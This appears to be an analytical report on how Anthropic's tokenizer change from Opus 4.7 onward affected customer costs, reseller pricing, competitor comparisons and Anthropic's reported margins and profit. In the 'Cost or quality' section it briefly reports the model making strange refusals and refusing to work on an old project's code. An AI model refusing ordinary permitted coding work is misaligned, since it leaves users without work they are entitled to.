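Subscribers also had complaints unrelated to the tokenizer. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes anger in May over a separate credit allowance for using outside agent tools. Some users said they were switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI offered free to new business customers for two months.

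### How much subscribers get for their fee

Subscribers still paid far less than API customers for heavy use, even with a smaller effective allowance. In June, SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from Anthropic and OpenAI and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit. It then priced the tokens at API rates, according to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*. TechSpot reported that a $200-a-month Claude plan could provide about $8,000 of usage and the equivalent ChatGPT plan up to $14,000.

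At API prices, the Claude plan's maximum usage is worth 40 times what the plan costs. With the new tokenizer, that usage covers about as much text as $6,000 did on Opus 4.6, which is still 30 times the plan's price. Moving to the API would make no sense for a subscriber who uses anywhere near the maximum, though most presumably use far less.

*Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) estimates that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take more than 40% of the computing that runs its models. At those shares, a dollar of subscription revenue requires about six times as much computing as a dollar of other revenue. Extra tokens used within a subscription's fixed limit bring Anthropic no more money unless the subscriber upgrades or pays for additional usage. One Hacker News user spent about $18 on additional usage after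 using up the weekly allowance with three prompts.

Megalaa and colleagues warn that a plan has no single dollar value, because it weights models and kinds of token differently from the API. Anthropic can also change those weights without telling anyone. SemiAnalysis measures the weights by repeating requests made up mostly of one kind of token and checking how far the usage meter moves. Running the same test just before and after Cherny's announcement could have shown the size of the April increase.

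Subscribers' complaints may have affected these limits. Megalaa and colleagues say Anthropic repeatedly withdrew planned cuts to its subscriptions, partly because OpenAI was winning goodwill by resetting its users' limits. Willison says that by late 2026 Anthropic was also giving Max and Team subscribers API credits equal to their monthly fee.

### What resellers charged

Companies that resell Claude often charge in their own units, with a multiplier for each model. Amazon's coding tool Kiro charges in credits, while GitHub's coding assistant Copilot counted "premium requests".

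| Reseller and period | Multiplier for Opus 4.6 | Multiplier for Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro, from launch | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GitHub Copilot, to 30 April | 3 | 7.5 |
| GitHub Copilot, May | 3 | 15 |
| GitHub Copilot, annual plans from 1 June | 27 | 27 |

Kiro set the 2.2 credit multiplier in *Claude Opus 4.6 support* and kept it for Opus 4.7, according to Kaviani in *Opus 4.7 is now available in Kiro*. By November, Kiro listed the same multiplier for every Opus model from 4.5 to 5. A task that costs 10 credits when Kiro chooses the model automatically would cost 22 credits on one of these models.

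Kiro's customers may be paying more even though its multiplier hasn't changed. Kiro tells them that lower effort levels use fewer credits, so the charge apparently depends on how many tokens the model uses. Unless Kiro adjusts for the tokenizer, the same text uses more credits. Users of the coding tool Cursor were in a similar position. When DarkCoderX asked on Cursor's forum whether Anthropic's higher API limits would stretch a Cursor plan further, Cursor replied that they would mainly reduce interruptions. Cursor's metering was based on Anthropic's price per token, which had not changed.

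Copilot's price increase was much too large for the tokenizer to explain. GitHub introduced Opus 4.7 at a promotional rate of 7.5 premium requests, then raised it to 15 on 1 May (*Claude Opus 4.7 is generally available*, 2026). Opus 4.6 cost 3, so the new model cost 2.5 times as much at first and 5 times as much later, while the same text took about a third more tokens. Copilot charged by the request, so a long coding task could cost a customer no more than a quick question. GitHub may have expected customers to give Opus 4.7 longer tasks, but it did not explain the multiplier in its announcement. It also launched Opus 4.8 at 15 (GitHub, 2026).

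The June prices suggest that GitHub had been undercharging for many models. For customers who kept annual plans, GitHub raised Opus 4.6 from 3 to 27 and Opus 4.7 from 15 to 27. It also raised Sonnet 4.6, which also has the old tokenizer, from 1 to 9, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 1 to 6.

Six weeks after the release of Opus 4.7, GitHub replaced multipliers for monthly customers with prices based on the model and the number of tokens, so token counts now directly affected their costs. The $10 plan included $10 of credits, and the $39 plan included $39.

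### Cost or quality

Many of the complaints in April were about the quality of the model's work. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the model and said he planned to use it for coding, but he also described bugs, strange refusals and problems with how it decides when to reason. On Hacker News, one user said it had refused to work on the code in an old project. Another said they had asked it to extend a system and got a separate, incompatible one full of placeholders. Customers who left over problems like these might well have left even at the old effective price.

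The two kinds of complaint overlap because failed attempts also cost money. One user would have paid more for good results but found that the model still cut corners. Another reported that the model got tasks right on the first try at least 20% to 30% more often. A 20% improvement would more than offset the 17% average rise in Jellyfish's records, but not a 33% rise in the cost of each attempt.

Cancellations are particularly hard to attribute to one cause. One subscriber who decided not to renew listed hidden reasoning, earlier limit cuts, Anthropic's rules on outside tools and a supposed decline in Opus 4.6, and mentioned the tokenizer only in passing.

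### Did customers change what they used?

Some people changed models or put off changing. One API customer stopped using Opus 4.7 after a day because it was too expensive. Another developer, posting on Product Hunt, had stayed on Opus 4.6 for an upcoming product launch and wanted to run benchmarks before switching, saying the tokenizer was reason enough. In May, a third was using Opus 4.7 only to plan software and Codex to write the code, because Codex seemed to use tokens more efficiently. There is less evidence that people lowered the effort level. Commenters recommended it, but few said they had done it.

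The developer Manton Reece (2026) expected more people to move to Codex, but slowly, because they were comfortable with their existing ways of working. Large companies may have been even slower. After talking to some of them in the summer, SemiAnalysis estimated that the biggest customers made up most of the revenue and were very unlikely to cut API spending that year. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, in Tom's Hardware, described firms turning to cheaper Chinese and open models because of AI costs in general, not the tokenizer specifically.

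Willison (2026) published July figures from the payment-card company Ramp, which tracks AI spending by 70,000 businesses. Opus 4.6 received 6.9% of their spending on Anthropic's models, four times the 1.7% that went to Opus 4.7. This gap might seem to show that customers rejected the newer model.

But Opus 4.8 had 28.0%. It came out on 28 May, six weeks after Opus 4.7, at the same list price. According to the unofficial reconstruction, it also had the same vocabulary. Customers who were willing to upgrade had little reason to stay on Opus 4.7, while those still on Opus 4.6 included people who rarely change models and people who had tested their software with that version. Customers who moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 were still using the new tokenizer.

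Together, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had 29.7% of spending, against 7.6% for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Part of that lead exists because the new tokenizer makes the same text cost more. Dividing the newer models' share by 1.325 to adjust for this gives 22.4%, still about three times the older models' share. Most of the spending on these four models had therefore moved to the new tokenizer by July, although customers may have accepted the higher cost in return for better performance. Weekly spending on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 between 16 April and 28 May, when Opus 4.7 was the newest Opus model, would better show how many customers avoided it.

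## Later prices and the cost of the same text

Anthropic kept Opus 4.7's tokenizer for its later models, so at the same list price, a dollar still buys less English text than it did on Opus 4.6. Some list prices have since fallen enough to offset this, though mostly for customers who reread a lot of cached text.

### Which models use the new tokenizer

According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, that small model, released in October 2026, has the same tokenizer as "Claude 4.7 and later models". The same text takes approximately 30% more tokens on it than on Haiku 4.5. Taken literally, the statement covers every Opus, Sonnet and Fable model that Anthropic had released since April. (Fable is a line above Opus, at about twice the price.)

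Playcode (2026) confirmed part of this from actual bills. The company sent each model a long request and a short one, asked for a single token in reply, and subtracted the short request's input count from the long one's to remove the tokens added around each message. The difference was 2,541 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 3,191 on each of Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a ratio of 1.26. The text appears to be a description of software tools in JSON. The 53-language test had found no change for JSON, but tool descriptions contain a lot of English.

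In June, Anthropic's pricing page still described the token increase as "up to 35%". This was a firmer limit than the launch announcement's "roughly", and much English text exceeds it. The page also showed that the instructions the API adds when a customer gives the model tools took 497 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 675 on Opus 4.7. If the wording stayed the same, the new tokenizer caused this 36% increase. The instructions took 290 tokens on Opus 4.8, which has the same tokenizer as 4.7, so Anthropic must have shortened them. Customers can also shorten their own standing instructions, and a 23% cut offsets a 30% increase in tokens.

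### Prices adjusted to Opus 4.6 tokens

On a newer model, text that takes a million tokens on Opus 4.6 costs about 1.3 times the list price per million tokens. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 use the old tokenizer, so their list prices need no adjustment.

| Model | List price, input and output | Adjusted input | Adjusted cache read | Adjusted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $5 and $25 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
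| Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | $5 and $25 | $6.50 | $0.65 | $32.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $5.20 | $0.26 | $26.00 |
| Fable 5 | $10 and $50 | $13.00 | $1.30 | $65.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | $13.00 | $0.33 | $65.00 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $10.40 | $0.26 | $52.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 and $15 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Sonnet 5 | $2 and $10 | $2.60 | $0.26 | $13.00 |
| Sonnet 5.5, since 7 October | $2 and $10 | $2.60 | $0.13 | $13.00 |
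| Haiku 4.5 | $1 and $5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.13 | $0.013 | $0.65 |
| Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 and $2.50 | $0.65 | $0.065 | $3.25 |

The prices for Fable 5.2, the newest of these models, come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the table assumes that the model has the same tokenizer as Fable 5.1. The adjustment is an average, so it doesn't fit every kind of text. List prices need no adjustment for Chinese, while the multiplier for technical English is closer to 1.47.

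Anthropic did not change its standard Opus prices for five months after April. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* described Opus 5 as a response to pricing pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from Chinese competitors, but it had the same token prices as Opus 4.8. The only large cut in that period was to fast mode, which generates output more quickly at a premium. Fast mode cost $30 and $150 on Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and $10 and $50 on Opus 4.8.

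The new tokenizer is a modest setback for customers compared with the earlier price cut. Opus 4.1, which had the old tokenizer, listed at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Opus 4.5 lowered these prices to $5 and $25. Opus 4.7's tokenizer raised the input cost of the same text by the equivalent of $1.50, reversing that much of the $10 cut.

### Opus 5.5 and cheaper cache reads

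Anthropic lowered the standard Opus prices with Opus 5.5, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, dates to 22 September. The list price for input is now $4. If the new tokenizer produces 1.3 times as many tokens for the same text, a price of $3.85 would have cancelled its effect. At $4, fresh input and output still cost 4% more than on Opus 4.6, while cache reads cost 48% less.

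A customer therefore saves money on Opus 5.5 if cache reads made up more than about 8% of the Opus 4.6 bill. For technical English, at a ratio of 1.47, the threshold is about 30%. In Ray's 80-turn coding session, the share is well above both thresholds. With the same messages and replies, the session costs $7.44 on Opus 4.6, $9.89 on Opus 4.7 and about $6.10 on Opus 5.5. A business that sends short, unrelated prompts and never uses the cache still pays slightly more than it did before April.

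Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* puts the saving over Opus 5 at about 40% for typical work billed by the token, and attributes it to both lower prices and fewer tokens per task. A later price cut helps separate the two effects. In October Anthropic halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5, which made most agentic work around 20% cheaper, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Halving that price would save 20% only if cache reads made up about 40% of the bill. If they also made up 40% of a typical Opus 5 bill, the price cuts alone would save 36%, and the model would need to use only about 6% fewer tokens to reach Anthropic's estimate. For customers who use the cache less, more of the saving would have to come from using fewer tokens.

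It is plausible that cached input makes up 40% of the cost. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* found a share of 35% in its coding runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens in its coding tasks and 27% to 38% of the cost, at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Anthropic has cut cache prices further than its other prices. A cache read used to cost a tenth as much as fresh input on every Claude model. It now costs a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. In a long coding session, these cuts can easily save more than the new tokenizer adds, though the session would cost even less with the old token counts.

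The price of Haiku 5.5 depends on the length of the prompt in new tokens. A prompt of 76,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 takes about 98,800 on Haiku 5.5, just under the limit for the lower price, and costs about 1 cent. A prompt of 78,000 takes about 101,400 and costs about 5 cents. Both are cheaper than on Haiku 4.5, where they cost nearly 8 cents, but some prompts fall into the higher price band only because the new tokenizer splits them into more tokens.

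Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, measured a ratio of about 1.25 for one long prompt and called it a "hidden price increase". That is fair, though the list price fell 90% at the same time. Anthropic estimates that Haiku 5.5 costs around 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. The tokenizer explains only a little of the difference between 90% and 75%, since at a ratio of 1.3 the same text would still be 87% cheaper. The rest must come from longer prompts in the higher price band, longer reasoning or some other change in use.

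### The price of Sonnet 5

Anthropic took a different approach to pricing with Sonnet 5, which uses the same tokenizer. It released the model on 30 June at an introductory price of $2 for input and $10 for output. The price was due to rise on 1 September to $3 and $15, the same as for Sonnet 4.6. Willison called the new tokenizer "effectively a 30% price increase", which would have been right at the planned standard price. According to a note Anthropic added to its launch post, the company made the introductory price permanent on 10 August.

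| Text | Token ratio | Change from Sonnet 4.6 at $2 | Change from Sonnet 4.6 at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, English | 1.42 | −5% | +42% |
| Declaration, Spanish | 1.33 | −11% | +33% |
| Python file | 1.27 | −15% | +27% |
| Declaration, Chinese | 1.01 | −33% | +1% |

A price cut of one third offsets any token ratio up to 1.5, which includes nearly every ratio testers have measured. At the introductory price, someone sending ordinary English paid about the same as on Sonnet 4.6, not counting any change in how much the model writes. The price rise planned for two months later would have added the tokenizer's full effect to their bill. Under Anthropic's rate card, promotional prices do not change list prices, so the August decision turned a temporary discount into a cut in the list price.

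Customers could reasonably take the lower price as a practical admission that the same text would have cost more at the old list price. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's reasons, because the note of 10 August gives none and competition would explain the decision just as well. By early September OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12, so a Sonnet at $3 and $15 would have looked expensive even to buyers who knew nothing about tokenizers.

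The price also does not show whether the added tokens cost Anthropic little to process, since a company can cut a price because its costs are low or because it is willing to earn less. Opus customers got no such discount in April, although the tokenizer and the approximate ratio were the same.

The next model used fewer tokens without a change to the tokenizer. Sonnet 5.5 launched at the same prices as Sonnet 5, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), it costs up to 30% less per task because it typically needs far fewer tokens. A 30% saving is about enough to offset a 1.4-fold increase in token count.

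### Comparing prices between companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have their own tokenizers, so their list prices per token are in different units too. Playcode ran 16 samples through each company's tokenizer. One TypeScript file of 2,888 characters took 898 tokens on the older Claude tokenizer and 1,178 on the newer one. Playcode reported that the newer count was 1.73 times the count on OpenAI's recent GPT models, which implies about 681 tokens on those models. The table converts input list prices to prices per million characters, assuming that Opus 5.5 uses as many tokens as Opus 4.8 for the same text.

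| Model | List price, input | Tokens in the TypeScript file | TypeScript, per million characters | English prose, per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | 681 | $1.18 | $1.07 |
| Opus 4.6 | $5 | 898 | $1.55 | $1.13 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 | 1,178 | $2.04 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | 681 | $0.94 | $0.86 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | 1,178 | $1.63 | $1.20 |

With the old Claude tokenizer, list prices were a decent guide to the relative cost of English prose, since Claude used only 5% more tokens than GPT. With the new one, it uses 40% more. List prices were never a good guide for code, largely because OpenAI's tokenizer is unusually efficient on TypeScript, averaging 4.24 characters per token. They weren't a good guide for Chinese either, but the new tokenizer didn't cause that, since a Chinese passage took about 434 tokens on both Claude tokenizers, compared with 300 on GPT and 256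 on Google's Gemini.

Adjusting for token counts can change which model looks cheaper. The list price for output is $25 for Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.5. For a typical English coding request, Playcode estimated that the new Claude tokenizer produces 1.5 times as many tokens as GPT's, which makes the Opus 4.8 output price equivalent to $37.50. Playcode sells access to all these models, so it has no obvious reason to favour one. However, its samples are small, and its estimate depends on its own mix of instructions, code and tool descriptions.

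Even careful observers sometimes still compare list prices. Willison wrote that Haiku 5.5 "exactly matches the price" of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, one paragraph before measuring Haiku's new tokenizer. If Luna uses the same tokenizer as the OpenAI models that Playcode tested, the same coding request would cost about 50% more on Haiku. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) similarly compared Opus 5.5 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was due to have the same list prices of $4 and $20 from 1 December. Playcode found that earlier Gemini Flash models needed only 9% more tokens than GPT. If Argon is similar, the same money would buy over a third more text from Google than from Anthropic.

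### Cheaper list prices and larger bills

Even a price per character would not predict the cost of a finished task, because models write different amounts. Playcode asked several models for the same drawing at their highest effort level. Sonnet 5 used 121,713 output tokens and GPT-5.6 Terra used 29,834. At list price, the output cost about $1.22 on Sonnet and $0.36 on Terra, although Sonnet has the lower price per output token. Fable 5.1 used 2.3 times as many tokens as Fable 5, although the two have the same tokenizer and output price. With only one drawing, the exact ratios mean little, but they are all larger than the biggest difference Playcode found between tokenizers.

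Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in a Stanford-led paper, *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*. They ran eight reasoning models on the same tasks and compared each pair's list prices with what the models actually cost. In the first version, which covered nine tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. In the revised version, which covers twelve tasks, including agent tasks, this happened in 32% of comparisons, or about 108 of 336 (28 pairs of models on each task). In the most extreme case, the model with the lower list price cost 28 times as much as the other.

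Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost more across all the tasks, so it must have used roughly five times as many tokens. A tokenizer could account for only a small part of that gap. The main cause is probably reasoning, which customers pay for as output and often can't see.

These comparisons are of limited use for choosing a model. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues ran each model at one reasoning setting, so a customer who lowered the effort level might see a different ranking. It also notes that the totals include the cost of wrong answers but don't break down what the buyer received. A model that costs more per attempt could still be cheaper per correct answer.

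OpenAI openly doubled the list price for GPT-5.5, whereas many customers accused Anthropic of raising the price of Opus 4.7 quietly. Playcode found that token counts for the same text are identical in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.1, so the tokenizer can't have offset any of OpenAI's increase. OpenRouter's results show that real costs still rose by only 49% to 92%, which means that replies got shorter or customers bought a cheaper mix of tokens in some other way. Costs for Opus 4.7 rose less, by 12% to 27%, but its list price didn't change. List prices alone would therefore overstate the increase for GPT-5.5 and show none for Opus 4.7.

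### Incentives when the seller defines the unit

A seller that bills by the token also decides what a token is and counts how many a customer has used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses the incentive this gives a dishonest seller to misreport tokens. In the paper's example, a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would pay twice as much for the same word and have no way to check the count. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party to a deal can profit from actions the other can't observe.

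In their model, the seller's profit on a reply is the revenue from the reported tokens, minus the cost of generating the real ones and any cost of working out what to report. Suppose a reply takes 600 tokens and the seller reports 795. At $25 per million tokens, the customer pays about half a cent extra. Nearly all of that is profit, because the seller still generated only 600 tokens.

Requiring sellers to publish the probabilities the model assigned to each possible token would help only to a limited extent. An unlikely split such as "Da", "ma", "s", "cus" would stand out, but a longer split that looks plausible might not. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard. However, they also built a quick method that finds plausible splits somewhat longer than the original, and the added revenue exceeded the cost of running it.

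Their remedy is to charge by the character. In most tokenizers, single characters are themselves valid tokens, so a seller could report "Dam" as one token or as "D", "a" and "m". If the single token costs less than the three together, the seller gains by reporting three when the model generated one. If it costs more, the seller gains by reporting one when the model generated three. To remove both incentives, the price of "Dam" must equal the sum of its characters' prices.

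No one has alleged that Anthropic misreported token counts for Opus 4.7. Anthropic announced the new tokenizer, lets anyone count tokens for free, and billed Playcode for exactly the number of input tokens that its counting service had predicted for Opus 4.8. That match is limited evidence because both numbers come from Anthropic, but the customers were complaining about a real change in how text is split into tokens.

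The incentive is also weaker when the model actually generates the extra tokens. If Anthropic's tokenizer turns a 600-token reply into 795 tokens, the model has to make 195 more passes. If generating a million output tokens cost the seller $10, about 0.2 cents of the extra half cent the customer pays would go on computing. The seller still gains as long as each token sells for more than it costs to generate and customers don't cut back or leave, so any seller of tokens has some reason to prefer smaller ones. This isn't evidence that Anthropic chose its tokenizer for this reason, particularly since it could have raised its list price instead, as OpenAI did.

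Charging by the character would have made the change more visible. On Playcode's sample of English prose, an output price of $25 per million tokens equals $5.63 per million characters with the old tokenizer and $7.52 with the new one. To collect the same revenue per token, Anthropic would have had to publish a per-character price a third higher. If it had kept the per-character price the same, customers would have paid the same as before and Anthropic would have covered the cost of the extra tokens.

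Sellers would have reasons to object to pricing by character, because their computing costs depend on the number of tokens and their profit would vary with how each text splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues show how a seller could set the character price to keep its average margin, but some customers would then subsidise others. Prices for the same text would also differ sharply between languages. By Playcode's character counts, the Chinese translation of the Declaration has about a quarter as many characters as the English one, though the two take almost the same number of tokens on Opus 4.7. A price per byte, which Playcode suggests sellers publish alongside the price per token, would narrow that gap, because the usual encoding stores most Chinese characters as three bytes.

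Neither per-token nor per-character pricing would control how much a model reasons. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines a seller whose system generates several separate lines of reasoning and returns the most common answer. The seller can keep generating after the answer is clear enough and bill for the surplus. Because the extra tokens are really generated, an accurate count wouldn't reveal the overcharge, and the seller would still earn more from them if it charged per character.

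## What Anthropic's accounts show about its own costs

In May, The Wall Street Journal reported a projection that Anthropic would have second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, and would spend 56 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, down from 71. The actual results became public on 26 October in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that revenue was $11.6 billion, operating profit was $974 million and computing spending was 48 cents per dollar of revenue.

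The two profit figures are not directly comparable. The projected $559 million left out stock-based pay, according to Analytics Drift (2026), while the $974 million counts it as a cost. Anthropic's adjusted margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash donations, was 19% for the quarter, or about $2.2 billion, so Anthropic beat its projection by far more than the difference between the two headline figures.

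Revenue was 6% higher than projected, and compute spending was about 9% lower. The tokenizer probably had little effect on either difference, because Opus 4.7 had been on sale for a month when the projection appeared, and Anthropic had presumably accounted for the tokenizer.

The table covers six of the seven quarters to September 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives compute spending for the latest quarter and for the first nine months of 2026. It also gives the ratio of revenue to compute spending in the second quarter. The earlier amounts follow from those figures and from growth rates reported by Parekh and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

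| Quarter | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.76 |
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $1.48 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $0.72 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

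### Spending rose while the ratio fell

Anthropic's compute spending for the half-year was $8.945 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported. This spending rose by about 64% from the first quarter to the second, while revenue rose by 144%, so it fell only as a share of revenue. The Decoder summarised the May projection by writing that Anthropic had "cut its own compute costs to 56 cents per dollar of revenue", which a reader could easily mistake for a fall in total spending.

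In the second quarter, compute spending rose by about 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. One likely reason is that the compute figure includes developing new models as well as answering customers' requests, as Sacra points out, and development spending doesn't have to grow with sales.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a quarter on training and 30 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers. Together, these costs come to 70 cents per dollar of revenue when quarterly revenue is $5 billion, and 47 cents when it is $12 billion. That drop is close to what happened at Anthropic, but in this example it occurs without cheaper chips or more efficient models.

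The ratio had also been falling long before Opus 4.7, from $2.51 to 72 cents in the year to early 2026, or an average of about 27% a quarter. Another 27% fall would have brought it to 52 cents, close to the actual 48 cents. The 4-cent gap needs no special explanation because the pace had varied a lot, with a fall of only 16% between the second and third quarters of 2025.

### A generous bound on the tokenizer's effect

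The tokenizer's extra tokens lower Anthropic's ratio of computing costs to revenue only if processing them costs less per dollar of revenue than the company's average. This is plausible because the average includes the cost of training.

Many of the added tokens in a coding session are also cache reads. Anthropic's later cuts to the price of cache reads suggest, but don't prove, that it had been charging well above its own cost.

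Anthropic's cost of serving the added tokens isn't public, but assuming it was zero gives an upper limit on how much those tokens could have lowered the ratio of compute spending to revenue. This estimate also assumes that half of second-quarter revenue, $5.78 billion, came from models with the new tokenizer, and that the tokenizer raised those customers' bills by 17%, Jellyfish's estimate for Claude Code users. Without the tokenizer, the same customers would have paid $4.94 billion, or $0.84 billion less. Total revenue would have been $10.72 billion, and compute spending of $5.56 billion would have been 52 cents per dollar of revenue. On these assumptions, the tokenizer explains at most about 4 of the roughly 23 cents by which the ratio fell.

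The general formula, where s is the affected share of revenue and g is the rise in those customers' bills, is:

ratio without the tokenizer = actual ratio ÷ (1 − s × g ÷ (1 + g))

The shares of revenue in the next table are assumptions, not figures from Anthropic.

| Assumed share of revenue | Rise in bills | Ratio without the tokenizer | Most the tokenizer could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 50 cents | 2 cents |
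| 50% | 17% | 52 cents | 4 cents |
| 50% | 33% | 55 cents | 7 cents |
| 75% | 35% | 60 cents | 12 cents |

The 33% is the increase for Ray's coding session with unchanged messages and replies, and the 35% is the top of the range Anthropic gave at launch. Even the last row explains only half of the fall, and it assumes a share of revenue that is probably too high to be possible. Opus 4.7 was on sale for 76 of the quarter's 91 days. Subscriptions, whose fees don't rise with the token count, made up 21% of revenue over the first nine months of the year. If that share was the same in the second quarter, the new tokenizer could have affected only about two thirds of the quarter's revenue, even if every customer who paid by usage had switched on the first day. The limit would be slightly higher because sales were growing.

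Half is probably too high as well, since many customers stayed on older or cheaper models. In Ramp's July figures, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 together accounted for 29.7% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models. Those figures are an imperfect guide, because by July Anthropic was selling other models with the new tokenizer.

The added tokens were certainly not free to serve. At the 30 cents per dollar in the earlier example, the $0.84 billion would have required about $0.25 billion of computing, and the tokenizer's contribution would shrink from about 4 cents to less than 1.5 cents. Anthropic also raised subscribers' limits to make up for higher token use. This raises the ratio, because it increased computing costs but not subscription fees.

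A shortage of computing capacity makes the tokenizer's contribution even smaller. The Decoder reported that demand sometimes exceeded Anthropic's capacity and that the company restricted some users' access. When every chip is in use, the tokenizer can't increase the number of tokens Anthropic sells. Those tokens cover less text, so revenue stays the same and more requests have to wait. The tokenizer could add revenue only if Anthropic had spare capacity or moved chips from research to serving customers.

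### Did the tokenizer help make Anthropic profitable?

The tokenizer could still have accounted for much of the quarter's operating profit. Revenue was $11.6 billion and expenses were $10.6 billion, so a modest change in revenue could have changed the profit substantially. If the added tokens cost nothing to serve, the $0.84 billion in the main case would account for 86% of the $974 million profit. If serving them cost 30 cents per dollar of added revenue, the tokenizer would have contributed about $590 million, or 60% of the profit. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, Anthropic would have made an operating loss without the tokenizer.

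The tokenizer could therefore have helped Anthropic reach its first profitable quarter, even though it explains little of the fall in the ratio. Anthropic's operating result improved by $2.64 billion from a first-quarter loss of $1.67 billion. In the main case, the tokenizer's $0.84 billion would be at most about a third of that improvement, so most of it must have come from elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that customers kept buying the same amount of text. A company with a fixed monthly AI budget would have received less text for the same money, adding nothing to Anthropic's revenue. The 17% rise in bills also includes the effects of everything else that changed when developers switched models, such as the higher default effort level.

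*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) names pricing power among Anthropic's strengths, along with its margins and business model. Pricing power, the ability to charge more without losing many customers, would help explain why customers accepted a higher effective price, but not why Anthropic changed the tokenizer.

### SpaceX's reduced fee

A temporary discount on computing could have had a larger effect than the tokenizer. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centres. According to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity was "ramping". Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

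*Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (Zitron, 2026) argues that this discount produced the projected profit. In Zitron's view, Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue, and the second quarter looked different only because SpaceX charged less for two months of it.

The full fee for May and June would have been $2.5 billion. A 39% discount would equal the whole $974 million operating profit. At half price, Anthropic would have saved $1.25 billion. Adding that back to its costs gives a compute cost ratio of 59 cents and an operating loss of about $280 million, so Zitron's argument about the profit is strong.

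However, the reduced fee may not have been a discount, because SpaceX was still bringing the capacity online and Anthropic may have paid less for having fewer chips to use. With the full capacity, it could also have served more customers and earned more revenue. Zitron doubted that there was much of a ramp-up, noting that Anthropic loosened its usage limits as soon as it announced the deal. If the agreements count as a lease, Anthropic may also have had to spread the total cost evenly over the term, so low early payments would not have lowered its reported expenses by the same amount.

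The third quarter is a better test because Anthropic owed the full fee under the agreements from July. The ratio rose to 58 cents that quarter, but it should have returned to the first quarter's level of about 72 cents if costs simply rose in line with revenue. Zitron had also estimated that Anthropic would soon spend at least $11.25 billion a quarter on computing, but the actual figure was $9.86 billion.

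Zitron suggested that Anthropic might also have counted customers' prepayments as revenue too early. But according to Sacra, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue at the end of June that it had not yet recognised, so it evidently wasn't booking all its contracts up front.

Zitron also doubted that the leaked figures fit with a statement Anthropic's finance chief made under oath in March. The statement said the company's revenue exceeded $5 billion "to date", which seemed far too low beside the leaked figures. Revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 adds up to $5.01 billion, so the statement probably covered the period to the end of 2025.

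### Demand, chips and efficiency

Growth in demand is the best-supported explanation for the lower ratio. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that its revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). He gave this as the reason for the company's "difficulties with compute".

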